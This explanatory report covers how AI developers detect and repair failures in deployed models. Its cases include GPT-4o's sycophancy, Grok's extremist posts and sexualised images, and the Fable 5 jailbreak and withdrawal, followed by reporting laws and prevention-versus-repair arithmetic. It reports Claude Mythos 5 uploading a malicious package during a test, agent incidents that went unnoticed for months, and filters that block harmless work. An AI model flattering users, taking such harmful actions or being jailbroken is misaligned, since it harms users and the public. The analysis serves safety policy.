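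Noticing the problem took about three of the five days. An instant rollback would have shortened the window to about four days, while a good test for sycophancy could have prevented the failure. The quick change to the instructions was worth making. If it removed half the flattery for the two days until the rollback finished, it did as much good as finishing the rollback a day earlier.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process. These changes give testers more authority, but a developer that acts on every vague doubt will delay some harmless updates.

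### Grok's extremist posts

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some code and accidentally restored old instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. Grok began to echo extremist posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

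xAI noticed on the morning of 8 July and turned off Grok's public replies that day, 16 hours after the change. Staff then ran experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible. In a statement reported by CBS News, the company credited X's millions of users with helping it identify problems quickly. Thousands of people can see a bad public post and complain about it, while a bad answer in a private chat usually has one witness.

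The 16-hour figure comes from xAI's own investigation. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) had linked the behaviour to an update over the previous weekend, which would make the window two or three days. xAI's later account is probably more reliable because it is more specific about the time and the cause.

xAI withdrew only Grok's public account, and Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that people could still talk to Grok in private. xAI turned the public account back on early on Saturday 12 July, after removing the old code. Two months earlier, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed a rogue employee for that change. Developers can reverse a change to instructions or code much faster than they can retrain a model.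 But an employee can also make such a change without the tests a new model goes through.

### Grok's sexualised images

xAI responded much more slowly to Grok's next major failure. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Many people used it to undress women and children in pictures.

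*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days. The New York Times reporters used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

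The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research organisation, estimated a higher figure of just over 3 million. Its count covered 11 days instead of nine and also included men and children. Its random sample of 20,000 images contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total. With only 101 examples, chance alone makes that total uncertain by about 20% in either direction.

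X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues, or on 9 January, according to Newswav. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that on 14 January X announced it would also stop Grok from undressing real people in images. Even the lower estimate works out at 200,000 sexualised images a day, so each day of delay caused great harm.

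This failure was visible without an investigation because the images were public. Musk had shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and on 5 January a woman posted a demand that a sexualised image of her be deleted. xAI had turned off Grok's public replies within 16 hours in July, so it could probably have turned off image editing just as quickly. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from deciding to act. X may also have had a commercial reason to wait. On 6 January its head of product announced record engagement on the site, though he didn't mention the images.

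The restrictions on X didn't stop people from making the pictures elsewhere. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that when xAI first limited the feature on X, people could still create pictures in the separate Grok app without paying. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot with photos of themselves after X had announced its new limits. Grok carried out 45 of their 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent*. In 17 of those cases, the reporter had said that the picture would be used to humiliate the person in it. The reporters were looking for failures, so this isn't a typical rate, but the test shows that the repair on X didn't extend to private chats.

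### Fable 5: three days from release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct how the report reached the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

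On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or take the model offline. At 5:21 pm Eastern time Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff.

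Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by 10 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived. Anthropic also had to ask the cloud companies that sold the models to cut off access, and Amazon's cloud unit said the request covered "all users in all regions" (Reuters' *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available, so most customers had an alternative.

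### The dispute over the order

Officials thought Anthropic had responded too slowly to a serious problem. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials say Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings before acting, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site.

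David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. If the officials were right about the danger, they had good reason to want the model offline before discussing the details. Anthropic itself had called models of this class too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards.

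Anthropic's side disputes much of this account. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said the order didn't explain the security concern either. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical evidence.

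Much of the dispute depends on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same tasks, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one working demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the withdrawal took very little away from attackers, who could have used one of the other models that evening.

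This evidence comes from a company with a strong interest in the answer, and it covers only what Amazon's report contained. The same technique might have achieved more with further work, but the officials who told Fox Business that the technique unlocked the model's full abilities gave no example. Anthropic also says that the government's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The public evidence favors Anthropic on severity, though its account of Friday's calls is no easier to check than the government's.

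The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order, and no classifier could have resolved the other reported concerns. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

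The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

CNAS treats the severity as unresolved and focuses on the lack of a process for settling it. It wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate the danger. The government would then choose a response to match the danger, which could be a patch, wider changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, for high risks, an end to public access. Under this plan, officials would have known how weaker models performed before deciding whether to act against Fable 5.

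The main difficulty is that CNAS sets no time limit for the assessment, and a dangerous jailbreak could do a lot of damage while officials reproduce it. Officials could reduce this risk by asking for a temporary restriction that lapses after a few days unless the tests support it. Identity checks would also help, because a developer that knows who its users are can restrict some without cutting off the rest.

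### Almost 19 days offline

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been online for three days before it was withdrawn, returned on 1 July after almost 19 days offline.

The model came back with the retrained classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also produces more false positives. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier may therefore have done little to keep that information from an attacker, unless the older model's own safeguards stopped the request.

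Building the classifier probably didn't take most of the 19 days. Anthropic's earlier estimate for many repairs of this kind was one to ten days, and the company spent about two weeks reviewing the report and evidence with the government and its partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to in return for the lifting of the controls:

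- to look for security risks and deal with them proactively
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick's department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change, so customers can't be sure the model will stay available, even if its safeguards work. Some European lawmakers called the US government's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners before its full public launch. Limiting a model before launch delays it for everyone else, but it doesn't break software that people have already built on it.

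Anthropic reversed its hidden filter on AI research requests much faster. Researchers objected within hours of the launch, and the company backed down the next day (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). By Anthropic's estimate, the filter affected only 0.03% of traffic, and the company could change it without anyone's permission and without withdrawing the model.

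### What a withdrawal can't reach

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because the model ran on computers it controlled. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute, a training company, pointed out that this would have been impossible with an openly released model. The developer of such a model can delete the official download and ask other websites to remove their copies, but people keep the copies they already have.

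People who want the old version of a model for misuse are the most likely to ignore a recall. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 1,000 of them use it to do harm. If 95% of the others switch to a corrected version and none of the 1,000 do, the recall removes 94% of the old copies but stops none of the misuse. A recall works much better against a malfunction such as flattery, because most owners would want the corrected version.

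Withdrawing a model also leaves its earlier outputs in circulation. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. If the same share of the estimated 23,000 such images remained, more than 6,000 were still there a week after X first limited the feature. X can delete its own copies, but not the ones that people have saved or posted elsewhere.

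If a jailbroken model found a software flaw, a developer that kept the records can at least warn the software's owner. The developer can't undo a decision that someone made because a flattering model encouraged it.

### Legal deadlines

Recent rules limit how long developers can take to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

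| Rules | Time to report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident, or the imminent risk |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |
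| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |

None of these rules sets a deadline for a fix. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly said the law's reporting system was meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner", but the law sets a time limit only for the report. The EU code goes somewhat further by requiring signatories to describe what they have done about the problem, send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved it, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Officials gave Anthropic the 90 minutes for Fable 5, and no incident-reporting law required it.

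A legal deadline for a full repair could do harm, because developers would often meet it fastest by blocking far too many harmless requests. A deadline for a first step to limit the damage would be easier to justify. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on the day it recognised the problem, for example, and xAI turned off Grok's public replies within hours of noticing the extremist posts.

The reporting deadlines also don't make developers notice failures sooner. The California Assembly's analysis described the 15 days as running from the incident itself, but under the final law they run from its discovery. Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in by its early Claude Opus 4.6 model, so the 15 days would have started only in August. If they had run from the incident, they would have expired long before anyone knew about it.

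Most of the failures in this section would probably fall outside SB 53. The law mainly covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and loss of control or stolen models that lead to death or injury. An update that makes a model flatter users doesn't qualify, nor does a jailbreak with no known victims. The EU code covers a wider range of harm, including serious harm to mental health and violations of fundamental rights, so it could apply to a case like Grok's images.

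American law sets a deadline for removing images of that kind, but the deadline does not apply to the model that made them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms had until May 2026, four months after the Grok images appeared, to set up a system for such requests. A victim still has to find each image and ask for its removal, while the model can keep producing more.

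California's emergency services office must report to the legislature every year, starting on 1 January 2027, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed (California Business and Professions Code, Section 22757.13). SB 53 requires the office to collect the date and a short description of each incident, but not the dates when the developer noticed or fixed it. Unless the office also asks for those dates, its reports won't show how long developers take to repair their models.

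## Which failures can be corrected in time

Suppose a problem causes 1,000 failures a day if the developer does nothing, and the model stays in use for 180 days. The table applies the exposure formula to several responses. The inputs are illustrative, though the 95% and 99% are similar to figures Anthropic has reported for its classifiers.

| Response | Failures before the fix | Failures after the fix | Total over 180 days |
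|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180,000 | – | 180,000 |
| Fix after 3 days that stops 99% | 3,000 | 1,770 | 4,770 |
| Fix after 60 days that stops 99% | 60,000 | 1,200 | 61,200 |
| Fix after 3 days that stops 50% | 3,000 | 88,500 | 91,500 |
| Classifier that stops 95% from the first day | 9,000 | – | 9,000 |
| Classifier, then the 99% fix after 60 days | 3,000 | 60 | 3,060 |
| Classifier, then the 99% fix after 3 days | 150 | about 90 | about 240 |

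To match the classifier, a developer that relies on repair alone has to fix a problem within about a week, including the time taken to notice and report it, since 1,000T + 10(180 − T) = 9,000 gives T ≈ 7.3 days. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update took about five days and would have met this limit, but the agent incidents that took months to notice would have missed it.

With the classifier running, each day of delay adds 50 failures instead of 1,000, so even a 60-day repair leaves fewer failures than the 3-day repair without it. This assumes that the fix works equally well on attacks that get past the classifier, which may be the hardest to block.

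### Why breadth can matter more than speed

The 3-day fix that stops only half the failures represents the case where attackers have reworked a jailbreak. It leaves more failures than a 60-day fix that stops 99%. Releasing the 3-day fix instantly would prevent only 1,500 more failures, while raising its coverage from 50% to 51% would prevent 1,770 more. It would have to stop at least 67% of failures to leave fewer than the 60-day fix. A developer can also release the 3-day fix first and replace it with the 60-day fix when that is ready, which leaves 32,700 failures.

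Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, show how much time broad repairs can save. In one example, a tester picks an attack at random from a fixed list in each round, and the developer repairs it. If each repair stops only that attack, the tester increasingly picks attacks that the developer has already fixed. Clearing a list of N attacks takes an average of

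N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) rounds

For 1,000 attacks, that is about 7,500 rounds. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, N becomes 10 and the average falls to about 29 rounds.

The result requires each update to preserve earlier protection, which retraining a classifier doesn't guarantee. It also requires a fixed list of possible attacks, but longer conversations and new tools keep adding new ones, so a developer might eventually block each attack without ever having all of them blocked at once.

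Real attackers also look for a way around each repair. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), researchers set AI agents to attack and repair ordinary software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of these rounds, the patch stopped the original attack in a test, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. Users of a hosted AI model can't read its patches, and the rounds weren't independent trials because they came from continuing sessions. The results are still a good reason not to judge a repair only by whether it stops the original attack.

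### When failures differ in severity

The totals so far count a flattering answer and a weapon recipe as equally bad. If one failure in a million caused a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe over the 180 days would be about 1 in 200 with the fast 99% fix alone, and about 1 in 4,000 with the classifier added.

Peng and colleagues, who developed the method of blocking a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, discuss when a developer can rely on such repairs. Three of their conditions concern the failure and the people who find it:

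- Each failure does limited harm, so the developer can repair the problem before serious damage builds up.
- An attacker needs access over a long period, so a repair interrupts the work.
- Well-meaning people usually find jailbreaks before attackers do, and use similar methods.

Developers can use bounties to encourage well-meaning people to look for failures and report them, but they have much less influence over how dangerous a single answer is. Peng and colleagues also point out that attackers may try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for something dangerous. That would give the developer an early warning.

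The four cases below meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Failure | Harm from one failure | Long access needed? | Likely first finder | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Usually small | No attacker involved | The developer or many users together | Fast rollback |
| Help with cybercrime | Trivial to severe | Often | Researchers or criminals | Filters for the worst requests, repair for the rest |
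| Help with biological weapons | Potentially catastrophic | Probably | Bounty participants, as far as anyone knows | Prevention, with repair as a backup |
| Harmful action by an agent | Sometimes severe and immediate | No | Often nobody for months | Checks before risky actions |

A single flattering answer usually does little damage, nobody rewords prompts to keep the problem going, and a rollback removes nearly all of the flattery. But a very large service can still produce serious cases in a short time. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had made a harmful decision because of the GPT-4o update, 500 people would have done so. Testing for flattery before release is therefore worthwhile, especially since the test doesn't block anyone's requests.

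**Cybercrime.** In a threat report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) argues that the greatest danger is AI helping attackers work faster and with fewer resources throughout an attack, rather than writing exploits at scale. An attacker who needs the model at every stage loses that help when the developer bans the account or blocks the jailbreak, so repair can limit the damage.

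Well-meaning people don't always find a jailbreak before attackers do. Researchers at Amazon quickly found one for Fable 5, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in attacks. A developer can reserve its strictest filters for requests that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, which Anthropic prohibits for that reason.

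### Biological weapons

Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a biological weapon. If that is right, a jailbreak that works for three days isn't enough, because a 30-day project would need ten of them in a row.

The assumption could be wrong, because an attacker might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker in that case. One of its own trials gives mixed evidence. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet, but every plan contained critical errors (Anthropic's February 2026 risk report). Newer models are more capable, so the same test might be less reassuring today.

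Anthropic said in the same report that it knew of no public universal jailbreak for its weapons safeguards since May 2025. Bounty participants and outside testers had found some privately, which suggests that well-meaning people were finding them first. Anthropic also pays contractors to search private forums for jailbreaks, but they may not have got into the right forums. The jailbreaks it did learn about took longer to fix than it had hoped.

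Some users disguise what they are doing instead of using an obvious jailbreak. McPhillips reported for CNN in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked several accounts whose work could have supported biological weapons. In the company's five case studies, users got around regional restrictions and hid the purpose of their research. Over 30 days, Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity. Some of that research may have been legitimate, but a developer can't wait for proof of harm when the harm could be a pandemic. The developer needs strong prevention even if most attackers would need months of help.

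### Harmful actions by agents

An agent can do damage in one step, before anyone can intervene. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model still took offensive actions, so correcting its information about the test would not have been enough to fix the problem.

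Such an action may go unnoticed for months. The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar's office questions whether Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

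Repair works better when somebody can undo the action. If an agent deletes a file that has a backup, the owner can restore it, and the developer can use a report of the mistake to prevent it elsewhere. Sending an email, publishing software or submitting a police tip is much harder to reverse. A developer can require a person's approval for these actions without slowing the agent's other work.

### The argument for relying mainly on repair

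Real use exposes a model to far more situations than any test does. Broad filters block harmless exchanges every day to prevent failures that may be rare. In the earlier example of a service with a billion exchanges a day, the filter blocked about 530 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it caught, for a total of 90 million harmless exchanges blocked over 180 days.

The filter looks much worse if the developer can already release the 99% fix in three days. Adding the filter would then prevent only about 4,500 more failures, and it would block roughly 20,000 harmless requests for each failure prevented. That is far too many to justify preventing flattering answers, but it could be justified for weapon recipes. The comparison also somewhat understates the filter's value, because the filter may cover many jailbreaks, while the developer has to repeat the repair for each new one.

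Filters can also stop people from doing useful work. Anthropic designed Fable 5's cyber safeguards to block penetration testing until it has better ways to limit such work to people it trusts. Yet Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticises the model's safety measures as heavy-handed and sees them as a sign that Anthropic wants to protect its lead over competitors.

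Relying on repair also has drawbacks for users, because developers need records to find failures. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns businesses that safety monitoring and potential government access to their data are now closely related concerns. A customer with confidential data might rather have a few more requests blocked than have a company store every conversation for a month.

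### The argument for relying mainly on prevention

The most dangerous users don't report their jailbreaks. If nobody else reports one and monitoring misses it, the fix after 3 days never happens and all 180,000 failures occur. The classifier would keep the total at 9,000 even if nobody noticed the jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack plans. A group like this won't enter a bug bounty. It may also need only a few useful answers, which a later patch can't take back.

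A report doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. According to *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, a researcher described several ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots in July 2026. In December, the researcher said that a jailbreak still worked and that the company wasn't answering emails. This is one person's account, and the jailbreak may be minor. But if the account is accurate, the delay was already at least twice as long as the 60 days in the slow-repair example.

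Developers can make strict filters less disruptive by exempting people with a legitimate need for the blocked content. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said that one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from its weapons classifiers. Other customers had a few hundred exemptions in total, not counting a separate service for people with US security clearances. Exemptions let researchers keep working, but each exempt account is another that thieves could steal to get around the filters.

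### Making jailbreaks narrow or expensive, then stopping them

Anthropic combines prevention with repair after release. When it introduced its weapons safeguards in May 2025, it described three tasks: making the system harder to jailbreak, detecting jailbreaks that still occur, and continuing to improve the defences. For Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or, if universal, very expensive to produce. It planned to use monitoring to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly.

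This strategy is meant to create the conditions that repair needs. A narrow jailbreak limits what an attacker can do before it is fixed. One that takes more effort to find gives Anthropic and its partners a better chance of finding it first, which is a goal Anthropic states for major jailbreaks. If an attacker finds one first, monitoring is supposed to shorten the exposure window.

Majumdar and Chavan's model also supports combining the two. A developer and an attacker race to find the same flaw. D is the rate at which the developer finds and closes the flaw before an attack, and F is the rate at which it repairs the flaw afterwards (1 divided by the average number of days). The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to spend on searching. The attacker's chance of winning the race is

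**1 − √(D × F ÷ K)**

K rises with the flaw's daily value to the attacker and the attacker's skill at searching, and falls as searching becomes more expensive. Once D × F reaches K, the attacker has no reason to search.

Suppose D × F is a quarter of K, so the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling either the discovery rate or the repair rate lowers the attacker's chance of success to 29%, and doubling both lowers it to zero. Doubling the repair rate also halves the length of any successful attack, so it reduces the expected time under attack by 71%, compared with 41% for doubling the discovery rate.

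These results depend on the assumption that both the attacker's gain and the developer's loss grow with each day the flaw stays open. That is reasonable for a criminal who keeps using a jailbreak to write malware, but not for someone who needs a single dangerous answer, because they gain just as much if the developer fixes the flaw an hour after they get it. Against that attacker, the developer's only useful defenses are to find the flaw first or make it too hard to find.

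Anthropic's strategy also depends heavily on detection, which has been its weaker part. In 2025, the company planned to use more powerful classifiers to search past conversations for jailbreaks. By February 2026, it had made this a lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. The 30-day record of Fable 5 conversations was meant to strengthen detection, but the record no longer covers eligible business customers.

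### What filters and reports contribute to each other

Reports help developers build better filters. Participants in Anthropic's weapons bounty get free access to a model, and the company can train its classifiers on everything they try, including attempts that fail. By February 2026, the bounty had an average of more than 100 active participants a month, and Anthropic had raised the top reward to $45,000. Many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one jailbreak can also block others that nobody has reported.

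Filters give developers more time to respond, and repeated blocks on one account can reveal a jailbreak while someone is still developing it. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that monitors a stream of prompts for signs of a new kind of attack. It uses the model's internal representation of each prompt before any answer goes out, so it doesn't require data on whether an attack worked. This could help developers notice new attacks considerably sooner, though someone would still have to confirm the alarm and build the repair.

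A filter can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's weapons classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people used those platforms then. Anthropic already sent identical test prompts to its own service and two cloud platforms to check that each blocked the same content. A similar check on the feedback platforms could have revealed the gap in the first week.
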